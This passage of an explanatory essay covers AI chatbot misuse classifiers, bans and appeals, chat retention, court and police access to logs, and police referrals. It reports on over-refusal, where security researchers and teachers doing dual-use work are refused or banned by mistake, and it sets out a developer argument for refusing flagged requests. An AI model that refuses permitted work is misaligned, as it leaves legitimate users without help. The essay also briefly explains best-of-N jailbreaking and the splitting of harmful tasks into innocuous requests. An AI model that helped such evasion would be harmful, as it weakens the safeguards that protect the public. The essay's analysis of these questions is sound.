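A security researcher may ask a chatbot for code that exploits a flaw, to convince the software's maker that the flaw is real. A criminal may ask for the same code, and no classifier can tell the two apart from the request alone. The same problem affects other people who do legitimate dual-use work, meaning work that could also help someone do harm. A biology teacher may want a diagram of how a toxin acts, and a moderator may need help interpreting a threat.

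Counting flags per account protects most users from chance errors, but it can make things worse for users who are often flagged by mistake. Suppose a company bans anyone who collects three flags in 100 conversations, and false flags are independent. An ordinary user with a 0.1% chance of a false flag in each conversation would have about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being banned. A security researcher with a 5% chance per conversation would have an 88% chance of being banned.

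The researcher's flags also have a common cause, like thirty reports from one organised group. After the first few, each new flag is mostly evidence that the user still works in security. A company can let researchers do more if they verify their identity, but those researchers then have to hand over personal information to do their normal work.

Language can make a similar difference, and an average error rate can hide it. Suppose 95% of innocent conversations are in a language in which the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, and the other 5% are in a language in which it wrongly flags 1.05%. The overall rate is still 0.1%. In a million innocent conversations, the less common language accounts for 525 of the 1,000 false flags, and a conversation in it is 21 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other language.

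If a group's name appears mostly in abusive text in the training data, a classifier may flag harmless sentences that contain it. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes training data added to reduce bias around demographic terms, and improved accuracy across forty languages. Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee similar error rates across languages, so a company should also publish false positive rates for each language and, where it can, for each dialect.

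The model card for OpenAI's image classifier breaks down missed abuse images by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. These misses hurt abused children whom nobody finds. The figures do not show whether a Black family's innocent photographs are more or less likely to cause a false alarm.

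Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say the company should investigate the causes and show improvement. They expect other child safety classifiers to have similar biases, since researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. Outsiders cannot check this because the other developers have not published model cards.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

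Anthropic has published counts of bans, appeals and reversals since 2024. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives the counts for the second half of 2024. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic gives the number of bans, and *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's campaign page about account restrictions, reproduces the company's figures for appeals and reversals. The last column shows reversals divided by appeals in the same period.

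| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, which the table does not show.

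Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase alongside the figures. Reversals may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or undid a large batch of bans caused by one error.

The figures cannot show a misuse classifier's error rate. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported location, which a harmless person can easily do. Many banned accounts may also belong to spammers who simply open new ones.

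The number of wrongful bans is equally uncertain. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of the total. If the users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably far too high because, as with YouTube's copyright disputes, people with good cases are more likely to object. But 42,000 is probably too low, since some innocent users will have failed to persuade the reviewer.

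According to No AI Lockout, OpenAI publishes no comparable table. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company "may" notify users of a penalty and the reasons for it, and that users can appeal by email or through its support service. It warns that people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending manifestly unfounded notices, may face action.

Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach the appeal form. Free users and individual subscribers banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data. This protection is valuable because someone with months of work in a chatbot can at least take it elsewhere while an appeal is pending.

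### When a miss could be catastrophic

Developers have a strong argument for refusing flagged requests even when most flags are wrong. Suppose that answering a dangerous request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an innocent one. Refusing is then better whenever the chance of misuse is above about 0.1%. A flagged conversation in the earlier example has a 9% chance of being misuse, which is far above that. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio of harms could be much higher than 1,000 to one.

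OpenAI followed this reasoning with ChatGPT Images 2.0. It asked a bioweapons expert to check images generated from prompts designed to help a novice make dangerous substances. In limited cases, the expert found the images accurate enough to be possibly useful. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model had high biological capability and applied a special biological policy to every input and output.

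The argument is weaker for bans. Refusing a dangerous request already prevents the harm that the answer would have done, so a ban has to be justified by what the user might do next. Developers can reply that a refused user will try again. If a classifier has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Closing the account limits the number of attempts until the person opens another account.

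That is a good reason to ban people who persistently seek dangerous help, but the company should be much surer before banning someone than before refusing a request. A sensible system would refuse requests at a low threshold of suspicion and have a person read the surrounding conversation before any ban. If waiting were too risky, the company could block only the user's biology questions, say, during the review.

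Strict thresholds can also be temporary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the models. To loosen these policies in the right places, the company has to find out which refusals were mistakes. Users who lose an account have a reason to complain, but someone wrongly refused once will often just rephrase the question or ask a different chatbot.

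## Who can obtain the conversations an AI company keeps?

A reviewer has to read a conversation to find out whether a flag was a mistake, so the company must keep it. A detective, an opposing lawyer or a jealous husband can obtain the same record, even if the user broke no rules.

### Why companies keep conversations

Companies keep conversations partly because many people want to return to their old chats. The main safety reason is that some misuse shows up only across many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of working, 400 attempts have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Each failure looks like a single refused request, so a company that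 discarded every prompt after checking it would not notice the pattern.

An attacker can also split a task into requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from the company's own IT staff.

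Logs can also protect users. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some misuse comes from people who have stolen a business's login details, and this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Older chats could also help clear someone whose partner used their account to enter prohibited prompts.

Stored chats also let OpenAI expose the Chinese police-linked campaign against dissidents. If the company had kept chats for only a week, the user's request to plan a smear campaign would have been gone by the time the status report on it arrived. The logs helped dissidents in that case, but a government might also want to use an AI company's logs to identify dissidents.

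The law sometimes requires companies to keep data. They have to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse even for business customers whose contracts otherwise forbid it to store anything, according to a footnote in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Courts and police can also require a company to keep data it would have deleted.

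### How long they keep them

The table gives the rules for consumer accounts, from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | Ordinary chat | Deleted chat | Chat kept for safety or review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit if OpenAI needs it for security or legal reasons |
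| Claude | No fixed limit, but the user can delete it | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Removed, except for copies that people have reviewed | Up to 3 years if reviewed, and longer where security requires it |

OpenAI does not have to delete a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows it to train models on them. Files saved to a user's ChatGPT library remain after the chat they appeared in is deleted. People who want less on record can use ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days, or turn off Gemini's activity setting, after which Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours.

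A false positive can therefore cause a conversation to be kept for two years instead of 30 days after deletion. In the earlier example of a million conversations, Anthropic's rule would let the company keep the roughly 1,000 innocent ones that the classifier flagged. The scores can outlast the text by five years, and during that time a user accused because of an old score could no longer use the conversation to show that it was harmless.

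Businesses get different terms. OpenAI keeps logs from its developer service for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic used to offer similar exclusions for all its models. On June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable ones, saying that their capacity for misuse was much greater. It admitted that customers would dislike the decision, and by September it had announced an option for customers to store the logs themselves.

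### A warrant for the author of a Sherlock Holmes prompt

From 2019, US Department of Homeland Security agents looked for a person who helped run at least 15 dark web forums with child abuse images and at least 300,000 users. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and its answers with the agent. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT had answered another with a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

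In 2025 investigators obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. It required OpenAI to provide the name, address and payment details of whoever had entered the prompts, along with that person's other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, but the investigators did not need it to identify the suspect, because he had revealed that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan.

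In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The police had good evidence against one person, and anyone else was very unlikely to have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers. The police used an established power to obtain a new kind of record, which is ordinary evidence-gathering. Searching everyone's logs to find a suspect would be function creep.

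Police could demand data on everybody who typed a given prompt. They already make such demands to Google about search terms, using what lawyers call reverse keyword warrants. Pfefferkorn points out that someone who looks up an address may be an arsonist, but could also be a party guest, a taxi driver or a person delivering pizza. ChatGPT had about 800 million users when the warrant became public. If one in a million had typed the same prompt, police would receive data on 800 people, at least 799 of them innocent if one person had committed the crime. Some of the 800 might have asked about an abortion or a protest, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight for them.

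OpenAI says it requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they concern, which should rule out the broadest demands. But a company can change its policy, and a judge can approve a broad warrant without following that policy.

The policy also requires American police to have a warrant or its equivalent to get a user's conversations, but only a subpoena to get a name or an email address. An administrative subpoena like those the department has used against critics of ICE could therefore reveal who owns a ChatGPT account, but should not produce the chats. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Police who are still preparing a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

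The table shows how many government requests OpenAI received, with the 2024 figures for comparison.

| Period | Account details and other non-content data | Chats and other content | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 requests to 794 between the last two periods. Pfefferkorn had predicted an increase once investigators learned that OpenAI could answer such requests, but the number of users may have grown too. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests, which police make without obtaining legal process. The content came from 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million users. Anthropic received 22 requests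 for data in the same six months and provided some data in response to nine.

These tables exclude American national security demands, which companies may report only in wide ranges. OpenAI can say only that it received between 0 and 249 in that half-year. The tables also omit chats that police read on a suspect's own phone, and police may get chats this way more often than from companies.

### Deleted chats and the newspapers' lawsuit

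The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, arguing in part that ChatGPT reproduces their articles and that users' chats could prove it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to VentureBeat (2025), the order covered free users, most paying subscribers and many developers, but not large businesses or universities on special plans. OpenAI didn't tell the public until June 5, so for three weeks people deleted chats or used temporary ones without knowing that the company had to keep them indefinitely.

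OpenAI held the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The obligation ended in September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*.

This was much closer to function creep than the dark web warrant was. Nobody suspected the users of anything, and they were not parties to the lawsuit, but chats that should have been deleted became potential evidence in it. The order was still lawful, and courts commonly require companies to keep records that may matter in a case. The publishers had a reason to want deleted chats in particular, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well have deleted the conversation.

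The publishers then demanded the conversations themselves, at first 120 million of them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for chats involving the publishers and hand over only those. Wang rejected that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang thought that removing the details and placing the logs under a protective order, which restricts their use, protected users' privacy well enough.

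OpenAI has since complied. In March 2026 Wang told it to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Removing names protects people less in chats than in many other records, because users describe themselves. Someone who mentions a small employer, a home town and a rare illness may be recognisable to anyone who knows them. But the publishers' lawyers have little reason to look for particular people, so the risk to any one user is probably small. The sample is also partly a record of OpenAI's own conduct, so it is a less clear case of function creep than the order to keep deleted chats.

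PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs among the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. In hindsight, that makes the publishers' demand for the chats look excessive, but they could hardly have known the number without a broad sample, and they do not have to accept a count by OpenAI's own expert.

Deleting chats quickly is also risky for the company. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

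### Chats as evidence against the people who wrote them

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post review (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), found 12 court cases that cited chatbot logs over the previous two years. The true number is surely higher, because police and litigants don't present everything they collect. In many of these cases, police or litigants found the chats on the person's own device.

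One was Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri whom police suspected of damaging 17 cars. He let them search his phone. He had described the damage to ChatGPT at 3:47 a.m. on the day it happened and asked whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. Michael Price, a defence lawyer quoted in the review, said most people consent when police ask to look through their phones, and that they shouldn't.

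In a Michigan lawsuit, a tyre salesman's lawyer agreed to let his former employer search the salesman's devices. The employer found that the salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email if a court demanded it. The judge awarded the employer part of its legal fees.

A third case involved a boy known in court papers as R.K.C., who had sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In one, written when he was 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyers say the chats did not affect the outcome of the case.

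All three are ordinary evidence-gathering. The searches concerned a suspect or a party to the lawsuit, and a plaintiff who claims a psychological injury has to expect questions about his state of mind. The amount people tell a chatbot is new. A company's rules on data would have made little difference in Schaefer's case, because the police read the chat on his phone.

When a litigant asks OpenAI for an opponent's chats, the company says it may object if the litigant has not first tried to get them from the opponent. It also says it notifies the user where the law allows (OpenAI (2026)), which gives the user a chance to object too.

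After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to write reports on possible defences, which he later gave to his lawyers. Federal agents found the reports when they searched his devices under a warrant. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

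Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, adds that the terms he had accepted allowed disclosure in legal disputes. Privilege might have applied if his lawyers had directed the work, since it can extend to outside experts who help a lawyer give advice. Heppner was convicted at trial in May.

Also in February 2026, a federal judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of Sohyon Warner, who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) presents the two decisions as reaching different conclusions, but a difference in the facts makes them easier to reconcile. Warner was preparing her own case, while Heppner had lawyers and was working independently of them.

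Courts can also make chats public. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI, which had earlier banned the attacker's account without telling the police. On December 3 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the attacker's chats secret and ordered their release on December 8, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). Passages with practical guidance on weapons or explosives will stay sealed. OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly under an American law about the privacy of stored communications. The chats are also ordinary evidence, since the lawsuits depend on what OpenAI knew, and the case shows that a company can serve its own interests by arguing for its users' privacy.

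### People who can open the account

Someone who knows a user's password does not need a warrant to read the conversations saved in the account. ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them, so an abusive partner who logs in could read years of questions about health, money or how to leave. Abusers already read victims' messages by logging in to their accounts. How often they also read chatbot histories is unknown.

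Deleting a chat removes it from view at once, and a temporary chat never appears in the history. Both protect better against a partner than against the police, who can still obtain whatever copy OpenAI holds. But an empty history may make an abuser suspicious, as turning off a tracking app can. A partner who snoops through someone's chats is abusing access rather than gathering evidence, and a company would not prevent this by shortening its retention period by a few weeks.

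Parents have a better claim to know what is happening. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. A parent who learns in time that a child is in danger may save the child's life. But an alert can also expose a child's private life, as the Gaggle alert reportedly did when it outed a student to an unsupportive family. An alert that warned of danger without quoting the conversation would often be enough, although some parents would then force the child to show them the conversation.

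Employers can also read chatbot conversations, as the title of the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* warns workers.

### What the remedies stop, and what they cost

Deleting chats sooner is the simplest protection against later demands, because a company cannot disclose what it no longer has. Google received so many warrants for people's movements that it stopped storing Android users' location history. But deleting chats sooner also makes slow attacks harder to detect. If an attacker completes a plan in ten steps, one every five days, a company that keeps chats for 30 days can see six or seven steps together, while one that keeps them for 72 hours sees only one. A patient attacker can space the steps further apart than any limit, so each extra month of storage catches fewer additional people while leaving everyone else's chats open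 to demands for longer.

Deleting conversations quickly also removes evidence that could help a banned user appeal, and it does not affect the copies on people's phones and laptops, where police and litigants often look first.

Storing flagged chats separately barely weakens detection. For its most capable models, Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations of affected business customers. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. At Twitter, such a system would have made it much harder for Ahmad Abouammo to look up a Saudi dissident unnoticed. But it would not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over chats, and flagged chats include some of the most embarrassing material a company holds, much of it from innocent people.

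Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

A third approach lets staff study patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses how people use Claude while protecting their data. Such software summarises conversations, groups similar ones and shows staff a description of each group. If it hides every group with fewer than, say, 50 accounts, staff are unlikely to learn much about any one person. They can notice a new scam that hundreds of people are attempting, but they would not have seen the account that exposed the Chinese operation. The software also needs the original conversations, so courts can still demand them unless the company deletes them afterwards.

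Encryption offers more protection, at least to businesses. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps a customer's chats either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns and report the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI, but not what anyone wrote. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also analyses chats automatically, but sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

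Both systems can still detect slow attacks while stopping curious employees from reading conversations. They should also leave the AI company with little content to give to the police, though investigators can still serve a warrant on the customer. A dishonest customer is a harder problem. A police department running a campaign against dissidents would not act on a warning about itself. OpenAI could still close the account based on its limited signal, but without seeing the status reports, it could not have told the public about the campaign. OpenAI reserves the right to require human-readable storage for particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, which reduces this problem but also reduces the privacy it promises.

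False positives also become harder to correct. If nobody at the company can read a conversation, wrongly flagged customers have to share it to prove their innocence. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results for customers with zero-retention agreements.

Some engineers want to go further with confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the server's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets outsiders check which software is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that this would give stronger guarantees than a policy can, but lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for businesses. It does not cover people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, who probably tell ChatGPT the most intimate things.

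The last remedy is legal. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege", on the principle that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. Laura Abelson, who teaches evidence law at Southern Methodist University, thinks courts are very unlikely to create one on their own, so legislators would have to. A privilege could cover the copy on a user's phone, which none of the technical remedies protects. It would not affect abuse detection if companies could still scan chats, but it would not stop thieves or partners from obtaining them.

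A full privilege would deprive courts of evidence. Prosecutors might have lost Schaefer's account of the damaged cars, and the Tumbler Ridge families might never have seen what the attacker wrote. OpenAI would also find it easier to keep damaging chats out of lawsuits against itself. Lawyers and doctors owe their clients professional duties that a chatbot does not, and much of what people ask ChatGPT would not be privileged if they asked a person.

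A narrower law could protect requests for medical or legal help and forbid demands to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt, while still allowing a warrant against a named suspect. Deciding which chats qualify for protection would often be difficult, because a conversation can begin with a question about divorce law and end with a plan to hide money.

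## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Police who want an AI company's conversation logs normally have to ask for them, and the company can object. In a referral, the company contacts the police without being asked. Its staff decide whether a user's words are a real threat, usually without speaking to the person, and the police may know little about the user beyond what the company sends.

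### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who would carry out the Tumbler Ridge killings the following February. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. After the killings, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see in June.

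The letter also describes a looser test, in which reviewers now allow that "a user may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" even though "there may be potential risk of imminent violence". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

Reviewers looked for a plan under the old test and look for a risk under the new one. Someone who writes for weeks about hating their classmates and admiring past killers may have no visible plan but could still be a risk. But many more people fit that description than will ever attack anyone.

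O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, 2026, says OpenAI changed the test "several months ago", which suggests that the change came before the killings rather than in response to them. OpenAI did not answer when asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change did come first, OpenAI might have identified the shooter's account by reviewing those it had already banned for violence. A company that loosens its criteria should apply them to recent serious cases as well as new ones.

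The ban achieved little. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. A dangerous person who is banned learns that somebody has noticed, and the company may no longer see what they do next. If reviewers ban someone over a threat of violence but don't refer it to the police, they should at least record why.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the killings could have been prevented. Whether he is right depends on what the police would have done with a referral, which nobody can know. Once OpenAI releases the attacker's chats, they should show how clear the warning was.

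### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Trained staff read a flagged conversation along with the messages around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They pass a small number of cases to investigators, who use structured criteria to assess the risk and get help from mental health experts on difficult cases. OpenAI contacts the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

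OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. With some 800 million users, that is roughly one referral for every four million people. Governments asked OpenAI for data at about twice that rate earlier in the year, so referrals have become a substantial way for chats to reach the police.

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The published information is consistent with one referral in 50 preventing a killing, which would mean that OpenAI saved about four lives that quarter and that police looked into some 196 other people. It is also consistent with one in 5,000, in which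 case the referrals probably saved nobody.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing particular figures. A count of arrests would not be enough to judge its referrals, because police can arrest someone over a bad joke, and a useful referral may end without an arrest, such as when a relative locks away a gun. The company would need to ask police how many of the reported threats they considered real.

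A case in Florida shows when reporting a user is most defensible. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly told ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to investigators quoted by The Daily Wire, he also wrote that he had waited for her at her gym with weapons and had texted her a rape threat. *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*, a post on a small website, says that he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and received eight years' probation. The chats identified a victim, and police could check her phone for the text, so they did not have to judge his intent from the chats alone.

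In a more troubling case, Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

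If the lawyer is right, investigators had only the user's side of the conversation. A line such as "he waits until the boy is asleep" reads differently after a request for help with a crime novel, or after a chatbot has suggested the next scene. The replies might also make the user look worse, for example if ChatGPT urged him to get help and he refused. In either case, a referral should include both sides of the relevant exchange.

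### Threats typed to Claude

The best-known referral by Anthropic also comes from Florida. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes an arrest report alleging that a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude on September 26 that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company told the police.

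Deputies arrested her at home, as *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff says she told investigators that she used AI like a diary. These are all allegations, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation.

The diary remark may matter in court because Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a diary does not expect a reader, but Anthropic's policies allow human review. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the company's safety review helps make a private message a crime. That would be an odd result of a system meant to prevent violence, even if the arrest was justified.

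Anthropic has also reported threats against itself. In August a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts local reporting that the man wrote this on a Friday and Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. Anthropic also banned his account. The man said he had been joking, and as of September 4 police had neither arrested nor charged him.

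Anthropic declined to show police the messages and cited internal policy, according to the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw. Withholding them protects a user's privacy until police get a warrant. But it leaves officers with an accusation they cannot assess, so they may treat a joke as seriously as a plan. If a threat is serious enough to report without a warrant, the police need to see the messages.

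Anthropic seems to have handled other cases differently. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) says the company has filed at least nine police reports this year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned Claude chats, and Anthropic gave police the users' identifying details even when its own security staff doubted the threats. The Focal is a small local site, but says it relies on police records. In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI a South Korean user's messages and data after he threatened its headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* says police visited him and found no dangerous materials. He may never have been dangerous, though the lack of such materials doesn't prove he was joking.

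Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure without a legal demand when the company believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa complains that the company's policies do not explain who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. The known cases make that a fair complaint. A wait from Friday to Tuesday is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless reviewers only saw the message on Monday night. A report that security staff doubted is easier to defend, because even a 5% chance of a shooting could justify a phone call, but that sets a lower bar for "imminent" and "credible" than most users would suppose.

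A company that reports threats against its own employees is both the possible victim and the judge of the evidence. It has good reason to worry. Brinsa mentions a man whom guards stopped in Anthropic's lobby after he said an executive would be killed. Boguslaw, however, describes a "person-of-interest process" in which Anthropic security tracks worrying behaviour over time, and argues that the company is also monitoring activists who oppose it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has reported anyone merely for criticising AI. Still, it would be sensible for someone outside its security team to decide these cases, using the same written test that applies to all others.

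### The argument for acting early

People who want companies to report more argue that chatbots leave less time to intervene. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones (2026) that vulnerable people can now produce, in minutes, a plan they could never have assembled alone. A chatbot can also make them feel that their anger is justified. If an attacker can get from a grievance to a plan in an evening, a company that waits for evidence of a target, means and timing may act too late. If the user has no close friends, the company's reviewers may be the only people who have seen the warning.

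A stalking victim makes a similar argument in a California lawsuit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. The next day, she says, the company's safety team reviewed the account, which contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. She says OpenAI warned none of them. If a court agrees that it should have, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more.

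One argument against looser reporting criteria is that companies would report more innocent people to the police. Real plots are so rare that, as with other misuse, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people, including novelists, people furious with their boss, and people frightened by their own violent thoughts. OpenAI acknowledges that users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. Reviewers can recognise a short story more easily than sarcasm, especially when they don't know the language or slang well.

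A wrong referral can do lasting damage. According to her parents' lawsuit, police strip-searched a Tennessee girl over an offensive joke she had written to her friends. A wrong referral may be even more dangerous if it sends armed officers who expect a gunman.

Deterrence is harder to assess. A man who is afraid he will hurt his wife might ask a chatbot how to calm down. If he expects the question to bring the police, he may ask nobody, which leaves his wife in more danger. It is unknown how many people stay silent for this reason, but companies could at least survey users or check whether people use crisis resources less after a widely reported arrest.

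An AI company can also take measures short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures suit doubtful cases because a user whose account is wrongly paused loses a few days of access, while a user wrongly reported to the police could be detained.

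### What therapists have to do

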